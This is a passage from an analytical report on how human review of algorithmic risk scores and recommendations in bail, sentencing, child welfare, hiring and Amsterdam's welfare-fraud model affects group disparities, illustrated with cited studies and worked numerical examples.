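Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall, but young defendants would have fared worse. The effect on racial disparities is much less certain. The 2019 simulations suggested that these disparities might have increased slightly, but the result was not robust. Virginia's overrides clearly protected young defendants from the tool's effects, but it is unclear whether they also protected Black defendants.

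### Kentucky's "moderate" defendants

In Kentucky, judges often overrode the 2011 law's recommendation to release everyone in the low and moderate risk bands without money bail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate in these bands from 63% to 100%, but the rate rose by 4 points. Full compliance would also have left no racial gap within the two bands, since the recommendation was the same for everyone in them.

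The racial gap grew after the reform, according to Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) summarises the two reasons Albright found, one of which is that judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Megan Stevenson, co-author of the Virginia study, described this kind of selective adherence to The Intercept, saying that "for white defendants, moderate risk was interpreted as low risk", while for Black defendants judges took the same label as a sign of higher risk.

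The other reason is that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. That can create a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 moderate-risk defendants, and judges in both release half of them before the reform. Afterwards, judges in the whiter county release 80%, while judges in the other still release half.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Release rate after the reform |
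|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Second county | 200 | 800 | 50% |
| Released in both counties | 740 (74%) | 560 (56%) | |

The reform opened an 18-point gap between people with the same risk rating. An auditor who checked each judge separately would find nothing wrong. Albright later confirmed that the lenient recommendations changed bail decisions, but white defendants benefited disproportionately.

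### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports that a child is being abused or neglected. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. It uses county records on the family to predict whether the child will be removed from home or reported again. Workers may close a case whatever its score, but they need a supervisor's approval if the predicted risk of removal is very high.

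A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's would have been. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with better data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the share of reported children whom the agency investigated, or would have investigated if it had followed the tool.

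| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude that workers reduced the tool's disparity by 10.8 points. That is correct as a comparison with the tool alone, but the first row shows that the disparity in workers' decisions changed very little after the tool was introduced. Workers kept most of the tool's extra disparity out of their decisions. Fogliato and colleagues analysed the same tool with different methods and also found that its adoption neither widened nor narrowed disparities, and that workers did not override it differently for different groups.

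The last row assumes that the agency would investigate every child the tool rates as high risk. That is 58% of children, more than the workers investigated, so a stricter cutoff gives a fairer comparison. If the agency investigated only the 26% of children in the tool's top category, the gap would be 11.7 points (32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children). A cutoff that matched the workers' investigation rate would probably still have produced a larger gap than theirs.

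These are raw gaps, and some of the difference may reflect real differences in risk. Comparing accuracy does not resolve this. The tool alone was right more often than the workers in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but less often in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the measure is fair, because an investigation can affect whether a child is later removed, and because workers were not trying to predict removal.

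Some time after the launch, officials in the same county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of real counts, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. Fogliato and colleagues, extending their 2020 study of this glitch, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, and that they still investigated families whose scores were too low. Workers showed a slight automation bias when closing a case required a supervisor's approval, but even then they mostly made appropriate overrides.

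The workers did much better than the participants in most of the experiments with biased advice. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had their own grounds for a decision. They need not have realised that a score was wrong, because someone who judges a family on separate evidence will disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one. However, most of the errors were mild, and they came from a technical fault, not a bias against one group. The study does not show that workers would notice if the tool overstated the risk to Black children by two points every time.

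People may also correct errors in one direction only. Fogliato and colleagues cite research from Maryland on sentencing recommendations that contained clerical mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh by mistake, but they became more lenient when recommendations for violent offences were too low by mistake. If a model is too harsh on one group and too lenient on another, judges like these would correct the harshness and leave the leniency in place.

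### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare different years, or compare workers' decisions with a rule that nobody applied. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They could look up a score for a random half of the households, from 1 to 20, that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

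When teams could not see the risk score, they investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar scores. Among children in the lower half of the risk range, the difference was 60 percentage points. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-risk Black children at about the same rate as other low-risk children. The researchers did not detect an increase in harm to the Black children whom teams no longer investigated.

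The sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Among Black children of all risk levels, access to the score cut the investigation rate by 13 percentage points, but that estimate is imprecise.

In the trial, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when teams had access to the score, though this result alone is only borderline statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others also shrank by half or more, but these reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the study reported them as highly significant when tested together because of a software error.

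Teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. The score summarises a family's history with the agency and does not include the new allegation. Meeting notes suggest that having the history in one number gave teams more time to discuss what it omitted. Teams with access to the score more often discussed who had custody, who else lived with the child and what had changed recently. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases.

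Grimon and Mills also calculated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under this rule, the agency would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than teams did without the tool. Gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income were smaller when teams had the tool than under the rule, although some of these estimates are imprecise. In this county, the score seems to have reduced a disparity in the workers' decisions, and the workers prevented other disparities that would have resulted from following the score alone.

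### Recruiters who chose when to look

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, by Kaya and Bogers (2026), compares recruiters, a model and the two together in real hiring. It covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, the model recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the list before searching the database by hand, or skip the list. Names, photos and genders were hidden.

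The study measures fairness as the chance that recruiters contact a woman in the database, divided by the chance that they contact a man. A ratio of 0.80 means that recruiters would contact 80 women for every 100 men if the database held equal numbers of each.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
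| Contacted when the recruiter looked at the list | 0.85 |
| … of these, candidates from the list | 0.79 |
| … of these, candidates from later searches | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiter and model is "more than the sum of its parts". They suggest that looking at the recommendations somehow improved the searches that followed. But recruiters chose when to look, often based on the job's apparent difficulty and industry. If they skipped the list more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, the ratio for skipped vacancies would be lower regardless of the list's effect.

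The study's figures suggest that something like this happened. The model's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.70 for all vacancies, so the ratio for those where they didn't must have been about 0.68. The contacted candidates therefore had a ratio about 20% higher than the model's in both cases (0.85 against 0.71, and 0.81 against 0.68). This calculation is rough because the published ratios are monthly averages, but it gives little sign that seeing the list made recruiters fairer.

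The comparison between recruiters and the model is more reliable because it can be made for the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the model's list, they contacted a more gender-balanced group than the candidates ranked at the top. The model may have learned its preference for men from earlier years, when recruiters could still see names and photos. Choosing more women did not seem to reduce candidates' interest, since vacancies with more balanced lists had, if anything, slightly more positive replies.

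The ratios do not show how much of the remaining gap is unwarranted. They compare candidates with everyone in the database, so a shortage of female electricians lowers the ratio for electricians' jobs even if recruiters are fair. Within job categories, though, recruiters still favoured men in about 85% of the 87. Jobindex also does not know which candidates the employers hired.

### Why the studies disagree

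The table sets out what each study found about disparities in assisted decisions, by race except at Jobindex.

| Setting | Compared with people alone | Compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Not measured | Smaller for about a third of judges |
| Bail, Kentucky | Larger | Larger within the low and moderate bands |
| Sentencing, Virginia | No clear change statewide, larger in the most responsive courts | Unclear |
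| Child welfare, Allegheny County | No clear change | Smaller |
| Child welfare, Colorado | Smaller for low-risk Black children | Smaller, though imprecise |
| Recruiting, Denmark | Slightly smaller, but for different jobs | Smaller |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the two columns are read separately. The favourable findings about human oversight come mostly from the right-hand column, and they are a poor reason to introduce a tool. In Allegheny County, workers seem to be an effective safeguard against the tool's disparity, but the county would not have faced that disparity if it had never bought the tool. The results in the left-hand column are more mixed, and several are close to zero. The Dane County bail trial, which found no clear effect on racial disparities, also belongs in that column.

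The direction of the model's bias explains a good deal of the right-hand column. Suppose that people follow the model in a share *w* of cases, chosen without regard to group, and otherwise decide as they would have done alone. The gap in assisted decisions is then

$$\text{assisted gap} = w \times \text{model's gap} + (1-w) \times \text{people's gap}$$

Overrides narrow the disparity when the model has a larger gap than the people overriding it, as in Allegheny County and at Jobindex, even if those people have no special insight into bias. The same habit of overriding widens the disparity when the model's gap is smaller. Within Kentucky's low and moderate bands, the recommendations had no gap, so overrides could only add one.

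The formula also helps to show where people did more than ignore the model. If Allegheny's workers had followed the tool in a quarter of cases and decided the rest as before, the gap would have risen to about 10 points (0.25 × 17.9 + 0.75 × 7.8). It was 7.1, even though Fogliato and colleagues found that decisions moved closer to the scores. Unless something else changed in the county at the same time, the workers must have been selective in a way that offset the tool's disparity. In Kentucky, the recommendations had no gap within the bands, so following them in some cases should have reduced the disparity there. It grew instead, because judges followed the recommendations more readily for white defendants.

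Selective overrides are more likely to help when people know something useful that the model does not. Colorado's tool left out the new allegation, and the agency trained workers on examples of what this meant. For instance, a child with no history might get a low score even if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. The mid-Atlantic judges also had extra facts, but many of these were poor guides to risk, and each judge decided alone and quickly. Working in teams may have helped in Colorado, where larger teams showed bigger gains in equality on some measures, although team sizes were not randomly assigned.

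Some overrides look worse than they are because the people making them have different aims from the tool. Virginia's judges could properly take youth into account, and Colorado's workers could consider whether another visit would help a family, not just how likely the child was to enter foster care. The bail judges have less of an excuse when their overrides raise misconduct, because the law in their city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

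Most of these tools are also simple. The bail tools add up points, and Colorado's is a regression that outputs a number from 1 to 20. Jobindex's model reads the text of CVs and job adverts, but it gives recruiters only a ranked list. None of the studies covers a language model that recommends a decision and writes out its reasons, as employers' newer screening software can. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, even bar charts explaining the predictions drew people towards a biased model. If written reasons have the same effect, people will override less often, and the disparity in assisted decisions will depend more on the model's bias than it did in these studies.

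## How the human's role changes where bias enters

A person's role in a decision determines which of the model's errors they can notice and at what point their own bias can affect the outcome. In the field studies, Allegheny's hotline workers weighed a score against a caller's account, Kentucky's judges could accept a recommendation or give a reason for departing from it, and Jobindex's recruiters chose whether to look at the model's list.

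| Role | Errors the person can see | Errors the person cannot see | How the person's own bias can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges first, then sees the output | Cases where the model disagrees with their own view | Errors they share with the model | In the first judgement, and in whose cases they are willing to reconsider |
| Judges with the output in view | Recommendations that clash with obvious facts | Errors that only further checking would expose, if the output discourages it | By trusting the output more for one group, or counting a fact twice |
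| Approves a default | Defaults that are plainly wrong | Plausible errors, since approval requires no analysis | In the choice of whom to make an exception for |
| Reviews only flagged cases | People wrongly flagged | People wrongly left unflagged | By clearing flags more readily for one group |
| Hears appeals | Wrong decisions against people who appeal | Wrong decisions against everyone else, and wrong decisions in anyone's favour | By believing some appellants more than others |
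| Supplies labels for the next model | Whatever the case file shows | How the case later turned out, and cases nobody sent for labelling | Directly, because the next model learns to copy their judgements |

One person can have several of these roles. A recruiter who approves a model's shortlist also supplies labels if the firm trains its next model on who got an interview.

### Reviewing only flagged cases

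Suppose a hospital's model flags patients for extra help, and a nurse checks every flagged file. Each of two groups has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need help.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged and in need of help | 80 | 40 |
| In need of help but not flagged | 20 | 60 |

Even if the nurse never makes a mistake, 80 patients in group 1 get help and only 40 in group 2. As with the Dutch benefit checks, the selected files would not reveal the gap, because four in five flags are correct in both groups. The nurse might notice that fewer flags come from group 2, but that could mean fewer of its members are ill.

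The nurse can remove people from the list but can't add anyone, so the only way to equalise the groups would be to refuse help to 40 patients in group 1 who need it.

Someone has to open unflagged files to find the missing patients. About 2% of group 1's unflagged patients need help, compared with about 6% of group 2's. A random sample of 500 unflagged files from each group would turn up roughly 11 and 32 such patients, which is enough to show the gap. A sample of 50 from each would turn up about one and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

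Staff who do see unflagged patients may take the missing flag as reassurance. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle deterioration because the system flagged nothing. If a model misses more patients in one group than in others, this habit will harm that group more.

### Approving a default: the Kentucky experiment

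A default takes effect unless someone departs from it. Kentucky's 2011 recommendation was close to a default because judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Judges already had access to the risk levels, so Albright could study the recommendation's added effect.

The study covers about 131,000 cases. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Relative to that group, the rate of lenient bail, meaning release without money bail, rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a baseline of 31%.

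Albright then looked at defendants close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the cutoff got lenient bail 6.5 percentage points more often than those just above it, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the difference was 12.7 points. The extra 6.2 points are an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cutoff who got lenient bail.

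However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing. To allow for this, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. She estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. The adjustment reduces the effect of the recommendation to 4.6 points at the lowest, or about 30%. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, among people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero, even though judges hardly needed a risk level to know that these defendants were low risk.

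Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lowers the personal cost of a mistake. If a judge releases someone who is then rearrested, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended it. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

$$P(\text{misconduct}) \times \text{blame for misconduct} > P(\text{jail}) \times \text{blame for jailing}$$

Suppose half of the people given money bail end up in jail because they can't pay. The judge receives 1 unit of blame for jailing someone and 5 for releasing someone who commits misconduct. The judge will set money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10% (0.5 × 1 / 5). If the recommendation halves the blame for misconduct to 2.5, the limit rises to 20%. The judge is now more lenient, although nobody's estimated risk has changed.

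Nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. Albright infers that blame mattered because judges changed their decisions without getting new predictions. Judges might instead have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk is tolerable, or preferred not to give a reason. Albright does cite supporting anecdotes, such as New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

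The same mechanism could make decisions harsher. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not match the risk assessment. A judge who expects such criticism has a reason to follow a "detain" recommendation even when it seems wrong.

The 2025 version of the study gives no results by race, but in the 2024 version Albright estimated that the recommendations raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, from nearly equal starting rates of 31% and 30%. Overall, Black defendants received lenient bail 9.3 points less often than white defendants. If the recommendations had been binding, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because more Black defendants scored as high risk.

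About three-quarters of the racial difference in the recommendations' effect arose because judges in whiter counties followed them more, and the rest was not statistically clear. A judge's response was about 4 points smaller for each additional 10 points in the Black share of the judge's defendants. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that those in racially mixed counties may have expected the recommendation to give them less political cover. This explanation is speculative because the link loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

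### Ability and threshold

If Albright is right, the recommendations changed how much risk judges would accept but did not make them better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, measures these separately as the criterion, which is how much evidence a person requires before acting, and sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell two kinds of case apart.

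Suppose two investigators each examine 100 fraudulent and 100 honest benefit claims. Both are equally good at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones, but one demands more evidence before accusing someone.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants accused | 60 | 89 |
| Honest claimants accused | 11 | 40 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 149 | 149 |

If *H* is the share of fraudulent claimants accused and *F* the share of honest claimants accused, then

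$$\text{sensitivity} = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where *Z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Both investigators have a sensitivity of 1.5. The first has a criterion of 0.5, which is strict, and the second has one of −0.5.

Now suppose a single investigator applies the high threshold to group 1 and the low one to group 2. Honest people in group 2 are nearly four times as likely to face an accusation as honest people in group 1. Yet the investigator is right in 149 of 200 cases for each group, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would find no bias.

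Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether recommendations move people's thresholds. They asked 290 members of the UK public to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants had no help, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations required less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Compared with people without AI, their criterion was 0.19 lower, or 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. In the fraud example, lowering the high threshold by 0.34 would raise the number of honest people accused from 11 to 18 per 100, and the number of fraudulent claimants caught from 60 to 72 per 100. People who explored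 the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those without AI.

A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. The estimated baseline was a very strict 1.16, so the recommendations moved participants closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task were better at it but had similar thresholds, and they conclude that expertise gives no protection. But the participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about judges or doctors. The study also did not involve demographic groups. It does show that an employer could introduce recommendations, see no change in accuracy, and miss a change in who is affected by the errors.

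### Judging first

Common advice is to form a judgement before looking at the AI's answer, because the answer can be very hard to ignore once seen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms alongside a suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians, like laypeople, deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

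The strategy worked in an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). The trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished assignments. The misleading AI recommendation treated the student's silence as disengagement.

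When advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own answer first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason, compared with those who saw the advice first. This would raise a success rate of 40%, for example, to 56%. When the advice was good, answering first made no statistically clear difference, although the estimate suggested a small loss, which Yan did not design the study to rule out.

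Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no such benefit in a trial with doctors, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then reduced its accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it.

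Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not help overall, and in the last block those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become less accurate as the AI got worse, so the problem was in their revisions. With only two possible answers and an AI that was always wrong, anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

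In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording. They meant this as a further sign that the system had failed, but it may have confused people. The finding that judging first did harm needs to be replicated, because each half of the trial had only 24 people.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Yan's trainees could check the advice against facts written in the scenario. The doctors had only their own hearing to rely on when they disagreed with a machine whose reported accuracy was 96%, and on average they rated their listening skill as middling. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the trial, even though those answers got no worse. An independent judgement probably protects people only if they have good enough reasons to keep it when the AI disagrees.

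Whether the person or the AI gives an opinion first seems to matter less when the AI's advice is good. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that compared its view with theirs. *AI as teammate in medical diagnosis* (2025) reports that clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%. Both groups scored higher than clinicians working alone.

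None of these studies measured disparities between groups. Judging a case before seeing the model's output can keep the model's bias out of a person's initial view, but it doesn't correct the person's own bias. A loan officer who underrates applicants from one group will still underrate them in that first judgment.

The more certain benefit is a record of what people thought before they saw the model's answer. Suppose a bank looks at applicants whom officers first refused but the model recommended approving, and finds that officers changed their minds for 60% of those in group A and 40% of those in group B. The final decisions alone would not reveal this selective adherence. First judgements are still an imperfect substitute for decisions made without a model. Officers may put less thought into an answer they can revise, and Glickman and Sharot found that people's first answers became more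 like a biased model's after repeated exposure to it.

### How appeals and decisions become labels

A successful appeal shows a bank that it was wrong to refuse a loan. Appeals therefore supply some of the information that selective labels leave out, but mostly about groups whose members tend to appeal. If the bank trains its next model on the final decisions, the model will learn from uncorrected refusals as if they were correct.

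When people supply labels with the old model's output in view, they pass on its bias. Suppose a model favours group 1 by 10 points among equally good applicants. Recruiters follow it in 80% of cases and are even-handed in the rest, so their choices favour group 1 by 8 points. A new model that copies those choices has an 8-point bias, the next has 6.4, and the fifth replacement still has 3.3. If the labels came from recruiters who had never seen the recommendations, the first replacement would have no bias.

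This example optimistically assumes that the recruiters have no bias of their own and that each new model copies their choices without exaggerating them. The image-recognition model that Glickman and Sharot trained on inconsistent human answers did exaggerate them. Independent labels cost more, because somebody has to judge the cases again without help. A firm could limit the cost by hiding the recommendation for a random sample of cases and training only on those.

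### Workload

Careful review takes time. Benk and Miller's participants spent an average of 29 seconds on a puzzle when they had only a recommendation, and 49 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. An employer who chose the slower method to get a more stable threshold would need about two-thirds more staff time. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* reports that intensive care staff may face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, and that they can become desensitised and respond late or not at all.

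A heavy workload lets more of a model's bias through and gives reviewers a less obvious way to add their own. Suppose a model recommends 100 refusals a day, of which 30 are wrong, 10 of them for people in group 1 and 20 for people in group 2. A reviewer has time to read 40 of the files properly and approves the other 60 refusals unread.

| Files the reviewer reads | Wrong refusals left, group 1 | Wrong refusals left, group 2 | Gap |
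|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 chosen at random | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 40 that look most deserving to the reviewer | 2 | 16 | 14 |

In the last row, the reviewer's idea of who looks deserving favours group 1, so the reviewer opens 8 of that group's wrong refusals and only 4 of group 2's. The gap grows from 10 to 14 even though the reviewer decides every opened file fairly. An auditor who checked only those 40 decisions would find no fault.

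*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) suggests planting known errors among reviewers' ordinary cases and measuring how many they catch. Unlike a trial held before adoption, this would test reviewers who don't know which files contain the errors. An agency could again compare how many they catch for each group. The planted files should be fictional, so that a missed error harms nobody.

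### Incentives and authority to disagree

People sometimes doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. It suggests that clinicians may accept a wrong recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

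Blame could have the same effect. Suppose a caseworker thinks a recommendation has a 60% chance of being wrong. A mistaken override would bring 3 units of blame, because the caseworker would have to explain it alone, while a mistaken acceptance would bring only 1. The expected blame is 1.2 for overriding (0.4 × 3) and 0.6 for accepting (0.6 × 1), so a caseworker who wants to avoid blame will accept a recommendation that is probably wrong. Overriding carries less expected blame only when the recommendation's chance of being wrong is above 75%. Telling this caseworker to be more sceptical would achieve little unless the agency also treated the two kinds of mistake more equally.

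Knowing more about AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 AI-trained physicians. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 73% among those who received some flawed recommendations, compared with 85% among those whose recommendations had no errors.

Legal tests of meaningful involvement check whether a person has the authority to change the outcome, but the effort required also matters. Kentucky's judges could change the outcome with a few words. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with a very high score, but not to investigate one with a low score.

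A requirement like Allegheny's can be a sensible precaution when the worst mistake is to leave a child in danger, but it makes a high score harder to override than a low one. If the model overstates the risk for one group, workers will need approval more often to decide against investigating that group's families, and some unnecessary investigations will go ahead because nobody requested approval. An agency could check for this by comparing how often workers request approval for similar families in each group, and how often supervisors grant it.

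## Where to make the correction

An organisation can counter bias by changing the labels and data, the model's training, the cutoff that turns scores into recommendations, what the decision-maker sees, or the rules on overrides. It can also monitor its final decisions. Each of these measures addresses some causes of bias and misses others, and people may respond to a measure in a way that cancels its effect.

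### One repair, three results

In the earlier lending example, the model recommended approval for 60% of group A and 50% of equally qualified applicants in group B, and the final gap was 15 points. Suppose the lender corrects the model to recommend approval for 60% of each group. The final gap then depends on what the loan officers do with the recommendations for B.

| Officers' treatment of group B | Gap before the repair | Gap after the repair |
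|---|---|---|
| Accept 90% of approvals and reverse 10% of rejections throughout | 15 points | 7 points |
| The same at first, but accept only 80% of approvals after the repair | 15 points | 13 points |
| Accept 95% of approvals and reverse 35% of rejections throughout | None | 6 points in favour of B |

In the last row, the officers had already compensated for the model. Under the original recommendations they approved 65% of group B (50 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.35), the same as group A. After the repair they approved 71% (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.35), so the repair made their decisions less fair even though it made the model fairer.

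A test of the recommendations alone would give the same perfect result in all three cases. The lender has to test the correction on final decisions, ideally by giving the repaired model to some officers before the rest. In the last case, the lender would also have to tell officers about the repair. If they then treated recommendations for both groups alike, they would approve 65% of each group.

### Labels and data

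Better labels and data can address bias that was in the records before anyone trained a model. The change can be easy when a better label already exists, as it did for the health algorithm whose makers replaced cost as the label with an index that included health. Otherwise someone has to judge the cases again, and those judgements may be biased too.

Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). City employees had decided whom to investigate and what counted as a serious problem. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud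 algorithm*. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

New labels can't change how people treat the recommendations.

### Adjusting the training in Amsterdam

Engineers can also keep the labels and change how much each case counts in training. Amsterdam tried this after its first tests of Smart Check.

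The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement staff, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Because a needless investigation is a burden, the city wanted each group to have the same share of applicants wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original model that show how much this choice of fairness measure mattered.

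| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was harder on Dutch ones.

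The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

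To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. The engineer counts each Western case with the label 1.25 times and each non-Western case with the label 0.83 times, so that both groups have 50. For cases without the label, the two weights are swapped. The model is then less likely to link facts that correlate with nationality to a need for investigation. This undoes the caseworkers' bias if that bias caused the difference between 40 and 60, but if the difference was real, the model learns something false.

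After the adjustment, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and the city's internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that evening out wrongful flags across nationalities overall could still leave migrant women worse off.

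In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model, and bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November, having spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

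Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cutoff that was too low, which would fit a model trained on data where cases worth investigating were so common. It has no such explanation for the reversal. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the test data. Chance may also have played a part. If there were equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women had been wrongly flagged, the margin of error on that 2.2-point difference would be about 3 points. The investigators' judgement matters too, because a flag counted as wrong only when they found nothing worth pursuing. If they cleared Dutch applicants more readily, more flags on Dutch applicants would look like the model's mistakes.

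*Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists three employees between the model and the decision: one who checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, one who investigated, and one who decided. The city also planned training and written instructions to counter automation bias. These steps could keep a wrongly flagged woman from losing her benefit, but they came too late to prevent the scrutiny.

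### Choosing a different model

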